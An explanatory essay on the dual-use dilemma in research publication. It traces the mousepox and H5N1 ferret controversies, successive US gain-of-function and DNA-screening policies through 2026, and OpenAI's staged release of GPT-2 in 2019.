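# The dual-use dilemma, from biosecurity to AI research publication

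## What is the dual-use dilemma, and who should decide?

The dual-use dilemma arises when the same research can serve both a good purpose and a seriously harmful one. Someone must decide whether to do the work, whether to publish it, and whether to withhold part of it. Scientists faced this problem before it had a name. Selgelid recounts in *Governance of dual-use research* (2009) that in the early days of atomic physics, Leo Szilard urged fellow physicists to keep findings about the nuclear chain reaction secret, but others made similar discoveries and published them. Governments have commonly censored nuclear science since then. Biologists continued to share almost everything, and the dilemma became pressing for them in 2001.

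That year a team of Australian scientists reported an experiment on mousepox, a virus that infects mice. The team wanted to control the mice that periodically overrun parts of Australia, and altered a mild strain of the virus in the hope that it would make mice sterile. The altered virus killed mice instead, including naturally resistant mice and vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and vaccination was then the only defence against smallpox. If someone could alter smallpox in the same way, that defence might fail.

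Nobody had broken a rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, two committees reviewed the proposal beforehand and raised no concerns beyond routine containment. The researchers had flagged a lethal virus as a possible but unlikely outcome. Once they had the result, they consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The Australian government had no objection either. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001. Press coverage was intense, and it picked up again that autumn after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The Federation notes that some scientists accused the team of giving terrorists a roadmap.

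Experts never agreed about the case. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) collects their positions: that the information could only endanger people; that the team should have foreseen the result and not done the experiment; that staying silent was riskier, because another group might make the same mistake with a contagious virus; and that publication helped the security field by prompting work on smallpox drugs.

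### A dilemma for people who mean well

The ethicists Miller and Selgelid (2007) use mousepox as their leading example in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. They define the dilemma as arising when the same research has the potential for harm as well as good, and they distinguish several things that the phrase "dual use" tends to conflate.

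The distinction between good and harmful purposes is not the same as the one between civilian and military purposes. A drug company that released a pathogen to sell the cure would have a civilian but wicked purpose. An army that studied how a pathogen spreads through air, to protect people from an enemy known to be planning an airborne attack with it, would have a military purpose that might be good. Miller and Selgelid also distinguish original users, who do the research or apply it as its authors intended, from secondary users, who use it for another purpose.

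The gap between those two groups of users makes the dilemma an ethical one for a researcher who intends no harm. She has to weigh what other people might do with her work. A thief might take a dangerous sample from her laboratory, or another scientist, or that scientist's government, might build a weapon from her results. The mousepox team had reason to pursue the work because plagues of mice do damage, but the risk that strangers would misuse the results was a reason not to. Governments face a similar problem, since they are responsible for both the health and the security of their citizens.

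Research meant to produce a weapon poses no dual-use dilemma. Miller and Selgelid treat it as impermissible, so they do not count the Soviet programme's alleged work on drug-resistant plague as dual-use research. An attempt to repeat that work to prepare a defence would count. The dilemma is most acute in such cases, because a defender needs to understand much the same things as an attacker. Between 1997 and 2000, a classified American project built a Soviet-model bomblet for spreading bacteria and tested it with harmless substitutes. Some government lawyers thought the tests lawful so long as the intent was defensive, but other officials objected that the device was still a bomb, whatever the intent. Outsiders can rarely verify intent. They can sometimes check quantities, but even a very small amount of some agents can do great harm.

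### Eleven experiments of concern

Miller and Selgelid use a list of "experiments of concern" to identify where such problems arise. These kinds of experiment need extra review because their results could help someone cause mass harm. Seven come from the US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change the range of species it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn a biological agent into a weapon. Miller and Selgelid add four: sequencing the genomes of pathogens, synthesising pathogens, any experiment with the smallpox virus, and reviving past pathogens.

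A place on the list is only a reason to examine a project more closely. Microbiologists routinely produce drug-resistant microbes in the laboratory, for example, because doctors need to know how resistance develops. The Council therefore wanted biosafety committees at each institution to review such proposals first and refer those that needed further consideration to a national committee. It preferred early review because scientists may already have presented much of a paper's content at conferences by the time they submit it.

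The Council wanted no government control of publication itself. It recommended that scientists and journals regulate themselves, and feared that a vague official category of "sensitive" information would deter researchers from biodefence work. The ethicists disagreed, and offered Miller and Selgelid's 2008 book of the same title as an alternative to the Council's position.

### Measuring the danger, or getting round it

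Miller and Selgelid propose a rough measure of danger that multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by the size of the harm, for instance in lives lost. As a hypothetical example, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths both come to ten expected deaths. But nobody has a good way to tell one in a million from one in ten thousand in such cases, and an error of that size makes the estimate a hundred times too high or too low. The estimate also needs biologists to say whether the work could yield something dangerous, security analysts to say whether anyone would use it, and public health specialists to say what an attack would do.

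The two ethicists distrust their own formula, chiefly because the probabilities may be little better than guesses. They argue that nobody could realistically have predicted that a project on mouse contraception would reveal a threat to the smallpox vaccine. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the team had named a lethal virus as a possibility, and one of its members, Ron Jackson, later pointed to four earlier papers reporting a similar effect in a related virus. The researchers misjudged the likelihood, which is still a good reason for caution about probabilities, and perhaps a better one than a complete surprise would have been.

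Their other reason is that the people involved respond to one another. Scientists may answer a more virulent strain with a new vaccine, and governments may answer a new threat with new rules, while terrorists adapt to both. A probability estimated at publication will therefore change. Miller and Selgelid add that a sum of future harms and benefits may give too little weight to the rights of people living now.

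So they recommend looking for a third option before making the trade-off. A journal might publish a result without the details needed to repeat the experiment, while scientists with security clearance repeat it privately to check the result. They would reserve this treatment for findings that someone could use directly for harm, such as the mousepox result, though they concede that directness is a matter of degree. The case for restricting other findings is much weaker, because those would need a good deal of further research before anyone could use them as a weapon.

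The third option, publishing without the methods, would not always work. Miller and Selgelid admit that sometimes the idea itself is what matters and any skilled reader could supply the method. Mousepox looks like such a case, since the team said they used a standard technique, so cutting the methods section would have withheld very little.

Withholding information can also do harm. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published their findings but withheld its genetic sequence, because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also kept most laboratories from working on a treatment. When others did obtain the organism, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed, so the secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

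American policy has left little room for partial publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that, under a 1985 directive, the government either classifies fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish it, with export controls as the only exception. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends criteria for redacting or delaying particular details, and tiered access to high-risk data for genuine researchers.

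### Academic freedom and the right to life

Any restriction on publishing can be challenged on the grounds that scientists have a right to publish. Miller and Selgelid take this claim seriously and base it on a human right to freedom of intellectual inquiry. Inquiry means seeking the truth by reasoning with other people, which requires communicating results and letting others test them, so the right covers discussion and publication as well as private thought. The university is the institution that embodies this right. On their account, a government therefore may not stop a line of research because the findings would embarrass it or hurt the economy, just as it may not pressure a judge whose ruling would be expensive.

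They reply that the right is strong but not absolute, and can give way to other human rights, above all the right to life. They ask the reader to imagine a scientist who accidentally discovers an easy way to make some microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. It would be prudent to tell only the people who could develop a vaccine, in confidence, until the vaccine was widely available. Insisting on publication even in this case, they write, is "frankly, indefensible". But a general worry about terrorism is not enough to justify censorship, and the censor has to show that the particular result carries a high risk of misuse.

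Another, more practical argument for openness is that science cannot progress without it. Miller and Selgelid find this inconclusive. Nuclear physics advanced under heavy secrecy, and companies advance while keeping trade secrets, but nuclear physics also drew on work that Einstein and others had published freely. Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox researchers, argues that censorship is pointless because so much dangerous biology is already in print. Miller and Selgelid reply that information scattered across papers is less useful to an attacker than a document that explains how to use it as a weapon, and that the worst discovery may not have happened yet.

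The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) accepted that some information is too dangerous to publish, although its 32 signatories, who included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, could not define it. It said that if an editor judged a paper's potential harm to outweigh its benefit, the paper should be changed or not published. The signatories also promised to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but they offered no way to resolve conflicts between the two commitments. Miller and Selgelid object to the authority this gives editors, because the signatories gave no reason to think that editors are any good at judging security risks.

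### Five ways to decide

Miller and Selgelid then compare five systems of control, running from the least restrictive to the most.

| System | Who approves the research | Who decides on publication | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | The researcher | Researchers and editors | Nothing |
| Institutional control | Committees at universities; companies and government centres for themselves | Researchers and editors at universities; companies and government centres for themselves | Physical safety and security |
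| Institutional and governmental control | As under institutional control | As under institutional control | Physical security, training, staff checks, and licences for dual-use technology |
| Independent authority | Local committees, with the authority able to overrule them | The authority, in the last resort | A binding code of conduct; the authority may also issue licences |
| Government control | Government, in the last resort | Government, in the last resort | Physical security, training and staff checks; government also controls licences |

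They reject individual autonomy because scientists have not always governed themselves well. One of their examples is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service carried out unethical research on people with syphilis. Many life scientists also know little about weapons, and all of them have careers that depend on publishing. The mousepox researchers could judge the biology but not how likely a terrorist was to get hold of smallpox, since what governments know about stray stocks of the virus is classified. They reject institutional control because it leaves out licensing, compulsory training and staff checks, and has no advantage over the stricter institutional and governmental system.

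They argue against government control on the grounds that officials tend to overvalue security and to expand their own powers. A government might also want dangerous research done and its results kept secret, which would lead other countries to suspect a weapons programme. Selgelid wrote in 2009 that scientists will probably lean towards science and security officials towards security, because of their jobs.

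That leaves the mixed institutional and governmental system and the independent authority, and Miller and Selgelid decline to choose until someone has designed both in more detail. The two differ more than this neutrality suggests, because choosing between them means deciding whether anyone outside science should have the last word on publication. Under the mixed system, a university scientist and an editor can still publish whatever they like, and every weakness of individual autonomy at the publication stage remains, as Miller and Selgelid acknowledge. An independent authority of scientists, ethicists and security experts with clearance could stop a paper. It would also cost money, and it might drive scientists out of important fields, because they wouldn't know until they finished the work whether they could publish it.

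In practice, American scientists kept the final say on publication. In 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government had set up after the Council's report, voted unanimously in favor of publishing a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The editor of *Science* later wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

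### Is the danger in the research?

All of this assumes that one can judge how dangerous a piece of research is by looking at it. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) deny this in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, and they quote the 2007 definition as typical of the mistake. They point out that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by working alongside others and cannot get from a journal article. A weapon also needs an organisation, because different teams must cooperate on research, large-scale production and testing. Studies of the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes document how much such problems held them back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, though Miller and Selgelid cite it as evidence that the threat is real.

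Investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a professional biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense. He already had the necessary skills, and a system built to keep dangerous outsiders away from laboratories would not have excluded him.

Part of this criticism goes too far. Miller and Selgelid acknowledge that would-be terrorists face obstacles, tell analysts to examine ability and opportunity, and include other scientists and governments as possible misusers. Skill and organisation fit into their formula as part of the probability of misuse, but they do not explain how to estimate either. Under their test of directness, an analyst asks how much more research a misuser would need, but not whether the misuser could carry out the published experiment in the first place. For most findings and most terrorists, the critics' evidence should greatly lower the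 estimated probability of misuse. That evidence does not address how much harm misuse would cause, and it dates from 2014 or earlier, when many synthetic biologists were working to make their field less dependent on craft skill.

Lewis and colleagues note that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a terrorist, but they still worry about the mousepox result. A finding matters more when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a weapon, and they judge this one to be a large piece that could lead to a catastrophe for civilisation. Another necessary piece is the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories. Henderson and Fenner saw no need to suppress the mousepox paper, but they were among those who wanted the last stocks of smallpox destroyed. Those positions are reasonably consistent if the virus is easier to control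 than the idea.

The benefits of research also depend on its setting. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, observes that companies must manufacture a vaccine, regulators must test it and health workers must deliver it before the research behind it can protect people. When these steps fail, as Evans thinks they did for pandemic influenza, a risky experiment has less benefit than promised. Governments could therefore act on research funding, disease surveillance and forensics as well as publication.

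These objections weaken the list of experiments most. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, conclude that the dual-use category never clearly identified which research needs more scrutiny. The list is still useful for prompting a review, but it cannot decide the outcome. If the outcome depends on who has the skill, materials and motive to misuse the research, biologists and editors are poorly placed to decide it alone. That strengthens the case for an independent authority, which Miller and Selgelid left undecided.

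### The same choice in an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory faces this choice with more kinds of things to release. It can publish a paper that describes a method, or the code that implements it. It can release the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the training. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. The laboratory can instead offer hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers and the developer can monitor that use and withdraw access. Hosted access resembles the third option, since outsiders get much of the benefit without the means to reproduce the model. Releasing weights is more like mailing out the organism with the paper. Many of these laboratories are companies, and under two of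 the five systems, institutional control and the mixed institutional and governmental one, a company decides for itself what to publish, as OpenAI did when it held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019.

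## How did biology handle the bird flu papers, and what rules followed?

In 2011 two teams of virologists reported that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in place of people to study flu. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The virus, H5N1, was devastating birds. It had infected few people, but more than half of them had died. It did not pass from person to person, but public health officials feared that it would one day mutate to do so.

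Such experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research. The term broadly covers any work that gives an organism new or enhanced properties, but in the debate that followed it came to mean work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the NSABB to review both papers before publication.

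### Redact, then publish

In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the papers without the details that would help someone misuse the research, the compromise Miller and Selgelid had recommended four years earlier. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board could only advise because it had no legal authority over either journal. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their research but agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it, though the pause lasted a year.

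Redaction would work only if the missing details could still reach the people who needed them. Health officials in countries with infected poultry might use them to look for the same changes in local strains, and vaccine and drug developers might test their products against the altered viruses. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and export controls and freedom-of-information law made one hard to build. Details shared with hundreds of laboratories would probably not have stayed secret. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

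The board met again in March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka's virus had killed none of his ferrets. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it either, but the six dissenters still thought the paper too dangerous to print in full. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as a controlled export and made him apply for a licence before he sent it to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

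Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was among the six. In a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, he complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. He also doubted the main argument for publishing, because the countries where H5N1 was common did not collect and sequence samples fast enough to act on a warning.

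Later events give his doubt some support. Public health laboratories do consult published lists of worrying genetic changes when they assess a new strain, and the ferret experiments contributed to those lists. It is much harder to identify an outbreak stopped or a vaccine made because of the two papers. H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it in March 2024. The laboratories knew what to look for, but nobody was testing the cows. There is also no sign that a terrorist or a government has used the papers, so the people who wanted to suppress them have not been proved right either.

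### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The controversy showed that the United States had no general policy for such research. In March 2012 the government issued one, based on a category the NSABB had defined in 2007, dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or military equipment. The word "directly" limits the category, as it does in Miller and Selgelid's account.

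The 2012 policy turned this definition into a procedure for reviewing research proposals. An agency first asked whether a project used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including the dangerous form of H5N1, and then whether the project could reasonably be expected to produce any of seven effects. Five of these effects largely overlapped with the National Research Council's experiments of concern. The other two were making a host population more susceptible to the agent and reviving an extinct agent.

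If the answer to both questions was yes, officials checked whether the project met the full definition of DURC. If it did, they weighed its risks against its benefits and reviewed a plan to reduce the risks. They could refuse to fund the project if no plan was good enough.

The ferret experiments would have met both tests. But Epstein points out that the policy held work that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than work that might cause a much smaller disaster. The policy also moved the decision earlier. The board had been reading finished manuscripts, by which time the viruses already existed and some results were public. A funding agency could now say no before anyone did the experiment, as the Council had wanted in 2004.

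### A virus that nature could make

In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, added a stricter seven-part test for proposals expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The virus had to be one that could evolve naturally. The study had to address a question of high significance to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. The researchers had to be able to manage both the risk of accidents and the risk of theft or misuse. They had to expect to share the results broadly, and the funding had to allow proper oversight of the work and how they communicated it. A department-level panel then decided whether the funding agency could pay for the project.

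Epstein considers the first criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus could arise in nature, studying it early might help people prepare. If it could not, the laboratory would be the only likely source of the disease, and the research would create a new risk for very little protection. The principle is attractive because no one has to estimate the probability of terrorism to apply it. However, someone has to judge what evolution can do, which the ferret experiments were an attempt to find out.

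Under the criterion on sharing, a project whose results would have to stay secret could not easily qualify, so when the department awarded a grant, it was in effect deciding that the results could be published.

### Accidents and the funding pause

In 2014 the debate shifted from misuse to accidents. Federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax instead of dead samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of this involved gain-of-function research, but it happened at institutions that should have had the best safeguards in the country. Earlier accidents abroad had been worse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) recounts that the SARS virus escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the 2003–2004 epidemic, infecting nine people and killing one. Redacting a paper doesn't prevent an escape, but declining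 to fund the experiment removes the risks of both escape and misuse.

Two groups of scientists issued rival statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, credible assessment of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer approaches. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. They added that risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately because results are often unexpected.

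Miller and Selgelid had worried about errors of a factor of a hundred, but the risk estimates that followed differed by far more. Marc Lipsitch, a leading member of the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year's work on such a virus in one laboratory had between a one in ten thousand and a one in a thousand chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, basing his estimate on his own laboratory's safeguards, calculated less than one escape with onward spread in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is millions of times higher than his.

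On October 17, 2014, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government then commissioned the assessment that the Cambridge group had asked for. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered it in April 2016. Much of it compared altered strains with natural ones, which reduced the need to guess how often people make mistakes in laboratories.

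The NSABB followed in May with recommendations that abandoned lists of pathogens. It proposed extra review for any experiment expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever the scientists started with. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a virus's properties before making it. Epstein answers that a rule for deciding whether to do an experiment has to rely on expected results, because the actual results aren't known until the experiment is done.

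### Four reviews in seven years

The White House adopted most of this in January 2017, and the health department resumed funding that December under its own version. The new policy required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, so it could also cover threats that did not evolve naturally. Researchers now had to expect to communicate their results "responsibly" rather than share them "broadly", which gave them some discretion about details.

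The department reviewed only four projects over the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet when researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. According to Epstein, either the respondents misunderstood the category or most of the work was escaping review. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the NSABB, estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do gain-of-function research of concern. If his estimate is roughly right, misunderstanding explains much of the gap, but a rule that so many biosafety professionals misread is itself seriously flawed. Critics also complained, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported, that the reviews were largely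 secret and didn't cover research without government funding.

Covid-19 made this technical dispute political. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of bat coronaviruses. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. They defined the term differently. Paul used it for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work that needed review under the 2017 policy. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too genetically different from the Covid-19 virus to have produced it. There is no definitive evidence of where the pandemic began.

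In May 2024, a new policy merged the rules on dual-use research of concern and pandemic pathogens. It extended review to moderately virulent pathogens and ended the exemptions for vaccine work and disease surveillance. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Benefits still had to justify risks, but the policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so researchers could now argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to outweigh almost any danger.

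### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order in which he ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. The deadline passed without a replacement, Reason (2025) reported. Scientists spent more than a year under a suspension with no permanent rules.

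The United States Government (2026) approved the replacement policy on July 20 and released it on July 28. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". One of these outcomes is reviving an extinct pathogen, so a project like the 1918 flu reconstruction would probably not get federal money today. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 rules, but those rules only called for a closer look at such projects and covered just 15 agents. The new policy can rule a project out and applies to any pathogen. It also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and for creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

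A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of the same outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after several people have examined it. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. A national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, on whether the work stays outside the prohibited category. The board includes specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement, and it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared their work was not a concern. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

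This board has some of the expertise that Miller and Selgelid wanted in an independent authority. But federal agencies set it up and it advises on funding, so the system is closer to government control in Miller and Selgelid's terms.

Microbiologists object mainly to the vagueness of the categories. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work ambiguous and warns that the bans will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The text supports the complaint about ambiguity. A scientist must decide whether a bad outcome is a "substantial risk" or merely something that "could potentially" happen, and the whole institution can lose its funding if the scientist is wrong. Whether the ban covers routine work on drug-resistant microbes depends almost entirely on how officials interpret "significant negative societal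 consequences". A footnote adds that the benefits of work on vaccines and treatments should count against the harm, so what looks like a flat prohibition still involves the old weighing of risk and benefit.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The suspensions under the 2025 order suggest that cautious officials lean toward being too restrictive. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects were halted, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that the rules were written to prevent. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the flagged projects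 will stay on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The government's text gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

### Publication, private money and AI

The 2026 policy gives no official the power to stop a paper. Journal editors "could consider" stricter review for potentially dangerous work, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the government does not intend to impede publishing. The government instead controls information through grants. Reviewers can consider information hazards, meaning harm from the knowledge itself. A scientist's plan for reducing risk may include limits on sharing information and a warning to the publisher before submission. Once an agency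 accepts the plan, the scientist must follow it as a condition of funding. The scientist therefore agrees to restrictions before knowing what the experiment will find. This is fairer than imposing them afterward, but it works poorly for an improbable result like the one in the mousepox experiment.

Privately funded research remains mostly outside the system. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for dangerous work in all its laboratories and report privately funded cases once a year, but the ban covers only federal funds. The government encourages, but does not require, institutions with no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that refusal may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. A separate programme restricts who may possess listed pathogens, regardless of who funds the research. Extending oversight further would need new regulations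 or a new law, and officials are studying both.

The policy treats AI much like other computing. Federal money may still pay for purely computational research, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Review begins when someone proposes to make the designed organism in a laboratory. This partly addresses Epstein's worry that the 2024 rules covered changes to existing pathogens but could miss one that an AI tool had designed from scratch. The policy does not restrict the release of the software or the designs. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field, a step that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts with an outright ban.

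That makes turning a design into a physical organism the main point of control. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. On November 5 the government issued a narrower rule, which 王 (2026) describes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days. It does not cover buyers without federal money or the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories.

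## What happened when AI researchers began to hold work back?

On February 14, 2019, seven years after the NSABB tried to have the bird flu papers redacted, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and it can write by predicting one word after another. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages. The law professor Crootof (2019) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that it turned a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news story. But it also wrote about fires burning under water, and only about half of its samples were reasonable even on popular subjects.

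OpenAI withheld the 1.5 billion weights of the largest version of its language model GPT-2, along with the training data and training code. It released a much smaller version, text-generation code and a technical paper. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These harms are far smaller than a pandemic, but the decision caused an uproar because machine-learning researchers expected one another to share their work.

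OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. Its announcement helped those researchers considerably by describing GPT-2 as simply a larger version of an earlier OpenAI model and explaining how to assemble similar training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. A competent team mainly needed money for computing. OpenAI had published most of its method and withheld the full model, while the NSABB had wanted the bird flu papers to report their results without the methods.

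### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of a model with time between them to study misuse.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data; selected partners received the two larger models |
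| August | 774 million | A legal agreement that other laboratories could use to share unreleased models, and a report on the experience so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

OpenAI's first announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version.

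Between releases, OpenAI and four partner institutions tried to measure the danger. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects what someone could do with the model's help, not its unaided output. The Cornell researchers later had readers score the text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. On that measure, most of the gain came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI released in August, and withholding the full model until November protected readers very little. The full model produced coherent text more easily, though,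 which would have saved a propagandist some work.

Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August the accuracy of the best automatic detectors was in the low to mid-90s per cent, and it fell when someone had trained the model further on a particular kind of text. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a website checked a million posts written by people, a detector that was wrong about 5% of them would flag 50,000, while one that was wrong about 0.1% would flag 1,000. In November OpenAI reported that its own detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model, and recommended using it only alongside human judgment and other evidence.

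Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of anyone misusing the model, though it had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### Was the delay worth it?

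Critics had begun objecting within days of the first announcement. Some thought the model was not dangerous enough to withhold, since people could already fake photographs and write lies by hand. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that faking media had never been so easy, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for publishing the model, but its author declined to say whether OpenAI had made the wrong decision.

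Others suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and some suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Outsiders cannot settle a dispute about motives, but Crootof argues that a developer can keep a system private and still explain what it does and why it is dangerous, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did publish test scores, samples and reasons, but it had chosen the samples by hand, and outsiders without the full model could not check whether they were typical.

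The most serious drawback of withholding the model was that most researchers could not study its biases or build defences against it. Such secrecy also favours large institutions over small ones. OpenAI reduced the problem by sharing the model with partners, but it chose those partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if their findings are unflattering.

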